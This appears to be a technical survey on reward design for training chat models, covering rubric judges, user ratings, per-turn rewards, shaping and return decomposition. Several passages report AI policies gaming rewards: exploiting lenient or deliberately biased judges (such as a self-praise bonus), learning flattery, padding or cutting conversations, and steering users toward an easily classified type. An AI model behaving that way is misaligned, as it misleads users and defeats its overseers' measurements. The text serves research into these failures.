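Some of the gains from rubric rewards are mostly stylistic. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared several rubric rewards under GRPO. Rubric-ARM-8B raised the policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 52.9 to 62.0, but with a control for style, the score rose only from 53.1 to 55.6. On a separate test, the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, while the other rubric rewards in the comparison raised that share.

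### Gaming the rubric

A third reply to the job question could call the plan brave and say the user should think about savings, what is wrong at work and going part-time, without asking any questions. A lenient judge that counts mentioning a topic as asking about it would give this reply 2.7 of the 3.6 points, or 0.75, more than the reply that asked the hard questions scored.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a strong judge or a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and calculated the weighted share that three leading models all rejected.

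| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common error, a third of the 53,447 cases, was giving full credit when a criterion required two things and the reply supplied only one. Another fifth came from accepting replies that addressed the right topic but didn't make the required claim, as in the job example.

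Better judging did not solve the problem. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the three leading models compared its replies with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a policy trained on them gains reward by adding material. They call the link between the rubrics' weighting and these changes correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

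Training can raise a model's score without making its replies longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on instructions with expert-written criteria, and the model's score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its replies became 33% shorter. The run was small, though, and the researchers measured the gain on the same 81 prompts they had used to choose the best checkpoint.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted quirks in a judge to see how one that nobody knew about would affect training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight set-ups, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. With the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench,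 compared with 47.4 after training without it and 42.8 before any training.

The policy found features sooner if they already tended to appear in good replies. When a feature was about as common in good replies as in bad ones, or slightly more common, the policy began gaming it by step 116. When the feature was much rarer in good replies, gaming began after step 450. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds for conversation, a policy would find warm agreement early, since it often accompanies good advice.

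Several fixes help a little. When early training on checklists produced overviews of an answer instead of the answer, the researchers added a criterion to every list requiring the reply to address the request directly, without padding. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on the harder part of HealthBench and 7% on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates the gaming before training and repairs the rubric accordingly.

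### One user's 3 is another's 5

Ratings are harder to compare than rubric scores because they come from thousands of people who use the scale differently, rather than from one judge. If Ana's ratings average 4.5 and Ben's average 2.5, a 3 is a complaint from Ana but mild praise from Ben. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would treat the two as equal, and would also learn to prefer the subjects that generous raters like to talk about.

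The usual remedy is to subtract each user's average rating from their scores, which turns Ana's 3 into −1.5 and Ben's into +0.5. Comparisons don't need this step, because a harsh rater and a generous one can both say which of two replies is better.

Centring has a price. Every user's average becomes zero, so if Ben rates low because the model handles his language badly, the correction erases the evidence. It also needs several ratings per user. Someone who has rated only once ends up with exactly zero, whether they gave a 1 or a 5. A compromise is to pull each user's baseline towards the overall average $\bar{r}$:

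$$b_u = \frac{n_u \bar{r}_u + k\,\bar{r}}{n_u + k}$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of ratings from user $u$, $\bar{r}_u$ is their average and $k$ sets how strongly the baseline is pulled toward the overall average. With $k = 5$ and an overall average of 4, a single rating of 2 gives a baseline of 3.67 and a centred rating of −1.67. The rating still registers as a complaint, but most of the difference between harsh and generous one-time raters also remains.

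### When users want different things

Centring cannot settle real disagreements. Suppose 60% of users rate reassurance 3 and hard questions 4, while the other 40% rate reassurance 4 and hard questions 1.

| Method | Reassurance | Hard questions | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 40% prefer it | 60% prefer them | Hard questions |
| Average raw rating | 3.4 | 2.8 | Reassurance |
| Average after per-user centring | +0.3 | −0.3 | Reassurance |
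| Centring, then dividing by each user's spread | −0.2 | +0.2 | Hard questions |

Comparisons count how many people prefer each response. Ratings also measure how strongly they prefer it, if the scale can be trusted that far, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh the majority. Dividing each user's ratings by their spread treats everyone's preferences as equally strong, so the majority prevails again. This seemingly routine statistical step therefore determines which group the model will please.

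Training then exaggerates the split in preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60–40 split becomes a score gap of 0.41, the same gap as if every user slightly preferred hard questions. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of hard questions by about 57. A model that initially gave each kind of reply half the time would end up asking hard questions 98% of the time, and two users in five would nearly always get the reply they dislike.

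Such conflicts are common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* notes that some people want detailed explanations and others want short answers. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. When a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint reveals a preference rather than a fault in the recipe. One response is to score replies for a particular user, as RLHI did with its summaries of users' tastes. That works well for the vegan recipe, but for the job question it would give people who like reassurance more of it.

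### Users or experts?

| | Comparisons | Reactions | Rubric and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Raters disagree, but each stays on their own scale | Few people react, and silence is ambiguous | The judge repeats the same errors, which a policy can exploit |
| Cost | Someone must read two replies for every label | Nearly free once a product has users | Judge calls for every sampled reply |
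| Transparency | A score without reasons | A score without reasons | A verdict on each criterion |
| Whose standard | Annotators, often following the developer's guidelines | Users who react | Whoever wrote the rubric, as the judge interprets it |

Averaging 25 scores from a judge reduces its random noise but leaves its biases in place. For training, the biases are worse.

The best argument for asking users is that they know things a judge cannot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise replies that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. A small model fixed it 53% and 26% of the time. For the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem 34%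 of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on that judge would conclude that the complaints were useless.

The evidence from real conversations is shaky because another model labelled which replies counted as fixed, and its labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators ($\kappa = 0.24$). But agreement was high (0.81) on errors the researchers had planted, and in those cases the judge still preferred the unfixed reply or called a tie 45% of the time for the large model.

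Users judge replies least reliably when they cannot check them. The programmers who worked with Copilot rated its wrong verdicts highly. A rubric can reward a reply that brings up notice periods or health insurance, which someone about to resign may not know to ask about. But the invented rubric also gives 0.72 to the opening of conversation B, where the user's satisfaction drops to 0.3.

Physicians broadly agree on what a safe answer about chest pain contains, but a careers adviser, an economist and a therapist would write three different rubrics for the job question. Whichever the developer picked would apply to millions of people who never saw it. So it seems sensible to let users decide whether a reply dealt with their situation, and to keep written criteria for facts and risks that users are likely to miss. Those criteria should put far more weight on what a reply must avoid than the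 8.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

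## One score at the end or feedback on every turn

GRPO converts conversation A's final rating of 2 into an advantage of −1 and conversation B's rating of 5 into an advantage of +1, then applies each advantage to every turn in that conversation. Training therefore makes all four flattering replies in A less likely and all four replies in B more likely, regardless of what each one contributed. If A's third reply also contained a useful warning about notice periods, training would discourage the warning along with the flattery.

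Rewarding satisfaction after each turn reverses the ranking, with totals of 2.5 for A and 2.3 for B. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, this small gap trains the model towards flattery as strongly as the final ratings train it away. Discounting widens the gap because B's user becomes satisfied late. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are 2.23 for A and 1.88 for B.

The example is built to favour final ratings, because B's user changes their mind in time to give a 5. Whether end-of-dialogue rewards work better in general depends on how much they reveal about individual replies and on what people remember when they rate the conversation.

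### Why one score teaches slowly

Suppose that the final score $S$ is the sum of $T$ turn effects $e_1, \dots, e_T$, which are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then $S$ has variance $T\sigma^2$, and its covariance with any one effect is $\sigma^2$. The squared correlation between them is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(e_t, S)^2}{\text{Var}(e_t)\,\text{Var}(S)} = \frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 \cdot T\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{T}$$

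In a conversation of $T$ turns, one turn explains $1/T$ of the score's variance, which is 25% for four turns and 5% for 20. If the effects follow a bell curve, when a reply in a 20-turn conversation is better than average, the conversation's score has a 57% chance of being above average too. In the other 43% of cases, training pushes the model away from a good reply. These errors average out over many conversations, but the number of conversations needed for a given precision grows in proportion to $T$.

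Turns are rarely independent. A model that flatters in the first turn will probably flatter in the fifth, so the effects of those turns rise and fall together. If every pair of effects has a correlation of $\rho$, the share becomes $(1 + (T-1)\rho)/T$. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 20 turns, the share is 34% instead of 5%. An end-of-dialogue reward is therefore much better at changing a habit that runs through whole conversations than at identifying a single bad remark. The user's mood and other noise in the rating lower the share whether or not the turns are correlated.

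Some methods try to recover the detail that a single final score leaves out. GELI, for instance, learns to divide a final score among the turns, and MICA trains on final and per-turn scores together.

### What turn scores miss

The value of a reply often depends on what comes after it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but a rater who sees only that turn cannot know how the user will respond or whether the chatbot will use the response well. A seller's high opening price also looks like a mistake until the haggling is over. In conversation B, the first hard question lowers satisfaction to 0.3, and only the later turns show that it was worth asking.

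Adding up or averaging turn ratings, even accurate ones, may not recover the user's overall opinion. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021), the mean of the turn ratings correlated reasonably well with outside raters' scores for whole dialogues, but not with the users' own scores. One possible reason, proposed in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), is that users give some turns more weight than others when they rate a dialogue. The model in that paper therefore predicts turn and dialogue ratings jointly instead of deriving one from the other.

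### The peak-end rule

Psychologists have studied how people weight the moments of an experience, mostly using unpleasant experiences. For *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose by about a degree, which was still unpleasant but less so. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

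According to the peak-end rule, people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues describe a colonoscopy study in which the worst and final moments also dominated doctors' and nurses' judgments of how much a patient had suffered. Replacing users with human annotators may therefore not remove the distortion.

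The peak-end rule has held up well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall evaluations. Duration had almost no effect. But the plain average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end measure, so these results don't show that people ignore the other moments.

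The peak-end score, which is the mean of the highest and last satisfaction, is 0.5 for conversation A and 0.9 for B. This agrees with the final ratings, whereas the plain averages of 0.63 and 0.58 rank A higher. The peak-end score favours the better conversation here, but it could as easily favour the worse one. If A had a fifth turn in which a warm farewell lifted satisfaction back to 0.8, its peak-end score would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 with no improvement in the advice.

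Studies of dialogue differ on whether early or late turns matter more to the overall score. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) regressed crowdworkers' final scores for chatbots on their ratings of each turn. Later turns tended to have larger coefficients, possibly because of recency bias, and *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* also found that later turns mattered more. But in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), early turns mattered most. Search may differ from chat because people want the main answer straight away, though third-party assessors also supplied labels in that study.

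These studies examined the position of turns but not their peaks. *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, a master's thesis (Uno, 2024), tested the full peak-end rule on recorded conversations between two people and did not find it. The thesis measured how participants perceived their situation, such as whether their interests conflicted, rather than how satisfied they were. A language model estimated those perceptions at each moment, and Uno suggests that poor estimates may explain the result. So there is some support for a recency effect in chatbot ratings, but not yet for the full peak-end rule.

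A recency effect would make credit assignment harder for early turns. If the final score is a weighted sum of independent turn effects with weights $w_t$, turn $t$ explains a share $w_t^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$ of its variance. If the last of four turns counts three times as much as each of the others, it explains 75% of the variance, and the first turn explains 8%, compared with 25% under equal weights. For the job question, the first turn is where the model either endorses the plan or starts asking about it.

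### Learning from preferences between whole conversations

Lang and colleagues tested whether judging whole conversations works better than judging individual turns. They built a simulated classroom, Education Dialogue, in which a small language model teaches a topic to another model playing a student. Each student has a preferred way of learning that the teacher does not know at the start. The training signal came from a larger model, Gemini Ultra, which read pairs of conversations and chose the better one according to a description of good teaching.

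The researchers trained the teacher on this signal in two ways. Multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the choices and maximises its score for the finished conversation. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) skips the reward model and seeks a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

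Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. During training, the policy competes against itself, with a KL penalty to keep it near the starting model. This avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption that all conversations lie on one scale. That assumption fails if, for example, judges prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

For comparison, Lang and colleagues trained a teacher on judgments of single replies. A judge saw two replies to the same message and estimated which would be better for the whole conversation. Gemini Ultra then compared conversations from the trained teachers.

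| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO variant against single-turn RLHF | 72% | About 94% |
| MTPO variant against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

In a second single-turn baseline, the researchers continued the conversation from each of the two replies and had the judge compare the results. This baseline still lost to multi-turn RLHF, winning 41% of comparisons under a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that such estimates become outdated because they measure how a reply works out if the old policy writes the rest of the conversation. As training changes the policy, the same reply may lead to a different conversation.

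The multi-turn methods judged whole conversations, but they also trained a value network to predict the final result from any point in the conversation. A reply got a positive advantage if the conversation then went better than the network had predicted. The experiment therefore supports combining whole-conversation judgments with a way of assigning credit to individual turns. It does not show how well it would have worked to give every turn the same advantage, as GRPO does.

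A preference between two conversations doesn't record how much better one is, but this hardly mattered in a second environment, where the policy sells cars and the reward is the price. Training on actual prices gave an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 from comparisons alone. When MTPO and RLHF both learned from a fixed set of preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The students, customers and judge were all language models, so these results show that the methods can satisfy a model's standards over several turns, but they don't directly measure human satisfaction.

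### Reducing many turns to one

GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, but a real user cannot repeat a conversation. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), get around this by learning to predict how a conversation will turn out after each possible reply. Their method, IterPO, relies on the Q-function:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,]$$

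$Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the model gives reply $a$ in conversation $s$ and the current policy $\pi$ writes all its later replies. For the job question, $Q^\pi$ could be high for the reply "How much have you saved?" even if it annoys the user at first.

Each round of IterPO has three steps:

1. Deploy the current policy, and record complete conversations and their outcomes.
2. For each recorded turn, calculate the return from that turn onwards. Then train a reward model to predict this return from the conversation so far and the reply.
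3. Run ordinary single-turn GRPO with that model as the reward. The policy samples several replies to the same recorded conversation, and the model scores each one by its predicted return.

Training needs neither a live user nor a simulator, because nobody has to answer the sampled replies. The developer then deploys the new policy and collects fresh data, which should limit the problem of outdated estimates that Lang and colleagues identified.

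The justification is a classical result called the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that a new policy $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ for one reply in every possible conversation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}[Q^\pi(s,a)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)] \quad \text{for every } s$$

Then $\pi'$ has at least as high an expected return over whole conversations. To see why, let $\pi'$ write one reply and $\pi$ write the rest. By assumption, this does not lower the expected return. The same is true at the next turn, so $\pi'$ can write that reply too, and so on until it writes all of them.

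The theorem assumes that $Q^\pi$ is exact and that the improvement holds in every conversation, including those that the old policy never reached. It also assumes that users respond to the same conversation in the same way from one round to the next. Jiang and colleagues prove a second version that allows for errors. It sets a lower limit on the gain, which is the new policy's expected return minus the old one's:

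$$\text{gain} \ \ge\ \frac{\text{average of } (\beta K_s - 2\epsilon_Q - \delta_s)}{1-\gamma}$$

$K_s$ is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one in conversation $s$, $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the learned Q-function, and $\delta_s$ is how far the optimiser falls short of the best policy in that conversation. The average is over the conversations that the new policy reaches. At $\gamma = 0.9$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies everything by 10, so an error of 0.02 in $Q$ could lower the return by up to 0.4. The experiments used no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), so the bound limits how much worse the policy can get but does not guarantee that it improves. Errors are most likely for replies unlike any in the data. If the deployed model always reassures people, its conversations contain no evidence of what a hard question would achieve. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting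 the model to vary its tone and length during data collection, though this requires a correction for the change in policy.

IterPO was tested in six negotiation games between language models, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. The reward depended on the deal and came only at the end. The table gives the expected discounted return on new scenarios for IterPO, a short-sighted version of GRPO with $\gamma = 0$, and a method that labelled every message by whether its conversation ended in agreement.

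| Negotiation | Before training | Short-sighted | Outcome labels | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

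Looking ahead made almost no difference when an item's price was the only issue. It helped more in most of the games with several things to trade. In two of these games, the trained policy learned to concede what it valued less to get what it valued more, without being directly rewarded for that tactic. The camping game was an exception, with the crude outcome labels beating both alternatives.

IterPO would be harder to apply to conversations about jobs than to negotiations. Every negotiation produces a reward, but most users leave no rating, so the model of $Q^\pi$ would have to learn from the few who do. Ratings are also noisier than the terms of a deal. Jiang and colleagues note that $Q^\pi$ could be difficult to estimate when conversations are long or very unpredictable.

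### Short-sightedness and the incentive to keep talking

Per-turn rewards arrive sooner, but they can favor flattery. A method that trains each reply only on its immediate score ($\gamma = 0$) compares 0.8 for flattery with 0.3 for the hard question in the first turn and learns to flatter, even though flattery leads to 0.2 by the fourth turn. Including later rewards in the return reduces this problem, but if the rewards are satisfaction levels, A still leads by 2.5 to 2.3.

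Adding up positive scores also rewards length. Twenty dull turns at 0.3 each total 6, far more than conversation B's 2.3. A policy could raise its total by withholding half an answer or ending every reply with a new offer of help.

Simple corrections create other bad incentives. If the designer subtracts 0.5 from each score, any turn that scored below 0.5 lowers the total, so the policy may do best by ending a difficult conversation early. Dividing the total by the number of turns removes the benefit of padding, but the policy can then raise its average by stopping after a high-scoring turn. Conversation A would average 0.8 if it ended after the second turn, before the user reconsidered.

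Discounted end-of-dialogue rewards also affect length. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a rating of 5 after four turns is worth 3.6 at the start of the conversation, less than a rating of 4 after one turn. Jiang and colleagues discounted deliberately, to encourage quick deals. The trained policies negotiated faster, and their deals improved in all six games. With the job question, the same discount would discourage the model from asking questions before it gives advice.

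### Rewarding the change instead of the level

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs met a similar problem decades ago. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts the case of a simulated bicycle whose rider earned a bonus for progress towards a goal. The program learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by riding in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a score $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state. In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, and $\Phi$ could be the estimated satisfaction at that point. The bonus for a reply that moves the conversation from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

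$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Adding up the discounted bonuses over $T$ turns, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the sum is the final satisfaction minus the initial satisfaction. A detour that brings satisfaction back to where it was therefore adds nothing to the sum, however long it takes.

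| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change in satisfaction | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| B: change in satisfaction | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| A: return from this turn on | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | |
| B: return from this turn on | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | |

The totals now agree with the final ratings, and rewarding changes removes the incentive to prolong a conversation. But the designer still has to train on returns. The immediate change for the first turn is +0.3 for flattery and −0.2 for the hard question, so training on immediate changes alone would favor flattery.

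Designers can easily forget to include the discount in $F_t$. Suppose one rewards the plain change in satisfaction but discounts the return at 0.9. Raising satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.8 and then letting it fall back earns $0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, so the policy can gain reward by repeating the cycle, as in the bicycle example. If $F_t$ also includes the discount, the cycle earns −0.095, the same as keeping satisfaction at 0.5 for both turns.

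### When the guarantee holds

Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F_t$ to an existing reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only bonuses of this form are certain to leave it unchanged. In conversations that end, the potential must also have the same value at every ending, usually zero. Otherwise the bonus adds more reward for some endings than for others.

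In the table above, the potential at the end is the user's actual satisfaction, and there is no other reward. Rewarding the totals of −0.3 and +0.4 therefore sets a new objective, maximising final satisfaction, and the theorem does not guarantee that this objective is good. If flattery had kept A's user happy until the last turn, rewarding changes in satisfaction would have favoured A.

A designer who wants the guarantee would keep the final rating as the reward, add the bonuses, and set the potential to zero at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses add up to −0.5 in both conversations, because both start at 0.5. A's total is 1.5 and B's is 4.5, so the gap is 3, the same as between the ratings. If the designer leaves the last potential at 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the gap grows to 3.7, because final satisfaction now counts on top of the rating.

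If GRPO adds up each conversation's rewards and gives every turn the same advantage, subtracting the group mean cancels a constant −0.5. Shaping that satisfies the guarantee then has no effect, and A and B still get −1 and +1. Such shaping can help only when the method calculates a separate advantage for each turn. The return from turn $t$ is then the final rating minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. If $\Phi(s_t)$ accurately predicts the final rating from the conversation so far, subtracting it removes the effect of earlier turns. In the model of independent turns, the last of 20 turns then explains all of the remaining variance instead of 5%. The first turn still explains only 5%, because the subtraction doesn't remove the effects of the 19 turns after it.

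The potential also has to be comparable across turns to be useful. A Bradley-Terry reward model leaves an arbitrary offset for each conversation history, and those offsets would appear in every difference between turns, adding noise to the bonuses without changing the optimal policy. A judge that predicts the final rating on a fixed scale would be a better choice.

Finally, the theorem concerns the best possible policy, and real training stops well short of it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates of value. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start, but a poor one gives it wrong estimates that it may not correct within a limited training budget.

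### A reward for learning about the user

Satisfaction is a poor potential for the job question because a useful question may lower it. An alternative is to reward what the model learns from the answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tested this idea in Education Dialogue, with students who had one of two learning styles. After each turn, a separate language model read the conversation and estimated the probability $p_t(u^*)$ of the student's true style $u^*$. The teacher then received a bonus based on one of these formulas, in addition to the reward for the whole conversation:

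$$\text{level:}\ \ p_{t+1}(u^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{change:}\ \ p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*) \qquad \text{log change:}\ \ \log p_{t+1}(u^*) - \log p_t(u^*)$$

If a question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the change is 0.4 and the log change is 0.59. Asking it again earns almost nothing by either measure, but the level formula gives another 0.4 for every later turn at 0.9.

Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the resulting conversations with those of a teacher trained without a bonus.

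| Bonus | Preferred for personalisation | Preferred for overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 63% | 40.5% |
| Change | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Log change | 74% | 57.5% |

All three bonuses made the teacher better at adapting to the student. With the change formula, it learned to ask about learning style in its first message. The level formula also made conversations longer during training, as the theory predicts, and fewer finished within the turn limit. In a direct comparison of quality, the teacher trained with the log-change bonus beat the one trained with the level bonus 81% of the time.

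The change formula avoided the length problem but still lowered overall quality. Wan and colleagues cite an extension of the shaping theorem to hidden user types, under which such bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. But their formulas as written do not set the potential to zero at the end, so the bonuses add up to the classifier's total gain in confidence over the conversation. They weighted this gain nine times as heavily as the reward without the bonus, which makes it a substantial separate objective. They also chose among checkpoints partly by conversation quality, which may make the results look better than they are.

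The bonus has to reward correct beliefs about the user. When Wan and colleagues rewarded the classifier's certainty regardless of whether it was right, the teacher started steering students towards one type. In one conversation, it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. A career chatbot with the same reward might learn to persuade every user that they are burnt out, since a user who agrees is easy to classify. To check whether a belief is correct, you need to know the user's true type. The researchers knew it because they had assigned a type to each simulated student, but nobody has that label for a real person who is thinking of quitting their job.

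## Dividing an end-of-dialogue score among the turns

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, wanted to train a chatbot on CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between pairs of people, averaging 31 minutes each. Afterwards, participants reported in a survey how positive or negative they had felt overall. This gives one score for the whole conversation, but the usual way of training on human feedback needs a score for every reply.

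### Fitting turn scores to a total

Return decomposition assumes that the final score $R(\tau)$ of a conversation $\tau$ is roughly the sum of hidden scores for its turns. A network $\hat r$ reads the conversation so far and the next reply and outputs a score. Training minimises the squared gap between the sum of these scores and the real total:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

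Suppose the network gives the four replies in conversation A (the flattering one) scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 2.8, but the user's rating was 2, so the loss is 0.64. Only the sum enters the loss, so the correction pushes all four scores down equally. The network learns to tell replies apart only from training on many conversations. If flattering openings occur mostly in conversations with low ratings, their scores fall over time.

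The sum also distorts comparisons between conversations of different lengths. A survey score of 80 comes to 2 points per turn over 40 turns but 0.5 over 160, so replies in the shorter conversation look four times as good. Subtracting the average score from each conversation's score before dividing it removes most of this effect.

The simplest way to divide the score is to treat all turns alike. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version called IRCR, which scores each move by the average final result of all episodes that contain it. This works in a small game, where the same move in the same position recurs often. Conversations almost never repeat exactly, so each reply gets its own conversation's score, and the network has to generalise from similar replies.

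*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the final score after every step, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Suppose the network predicts a rating of 3.5 at the start of conversation B (the one with hard questions), then 3.1 after the first question, and 3.6, 4.4 and 5.0 after the next three turns. The credits are −0.4, +0.5, +0.8 and +0.6, which add up to 1.5, the amount by which the final rating exceeded the first prediction. The arithmetic is the same as in potential-based shaping, but RUDDER replaces the final reward instead of adding to it. It also adds any remaining prediction error at the end, so every episode keeps its true total and the best policy stays the same.

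In designing RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues had to deal with a problem they call explaining away. If the user's last message is "this really helped", a network can predict the rating from that message alone, and the earlier replies that helped get no credit. They therefore feed the network only the differences between successive steps, so that it has to register each cause when it occurs. This suits video games, where the difference is a change in pixels, but it would probably work less well in conversation, because people keep referring back to what came before. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard method sped up learning in 32 and raised final scores in 29, with the clearest gains where rewards came late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistributing rewards can also produce spurious ones.

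Ren and colleagues' own method, randomised return decomposition (RRD), was designed to save computation. The network scores only $K$ randomly chosen turns out of $T$, and the method multiplies their sum by $T/K$ to estimate the total. Ren and colleagues proved that, on average, this adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{penalty} = T^2 \cdot \text{Var}_t[\hat r] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

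Here $\text{Var}_t[\hat r]$ is the variance of the turn scores within a conversation, so the penalty favours smooth scores. The penalty disappears when $K = T$, and the best solution when $K = 1$ is uniform division. For 160 turns and $K = 32$, turn scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 add about 26 to the loss. Ren and colleagues found this smoothing crucial to performance, because there are far fewer final scores than turns and many poor solutions fit the totals. But smoothing also makes it harder to identify a single decisive turn.

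### A facial expression as a hint

Lee and colleagues combined RRD with a second source of information, the listener's face. Their method is called GELI, for "global explicit" (the survey answer) and "local implicit" (the face). An image classifier labelled the listener's expression after each utterance, and the hint $h_t$ was 1 if the expression was positive and 0 otherwise. The reward model then minimised a joint loss:

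$$L = \lambda L_{\text{sum}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - \hat r(s_t,a_t))^2\big]$$

The researchers used the RRD version of $L_{\text{sum}}$. The reward model takes only text as input, so it can later score a chatbot's replies without facial data. To check the facial-expression hint, annotators read the text alone and judged whether each utterance would make the listener feel good. They said yes significantly more often for utterances to which the listener had responded with a positive expression.

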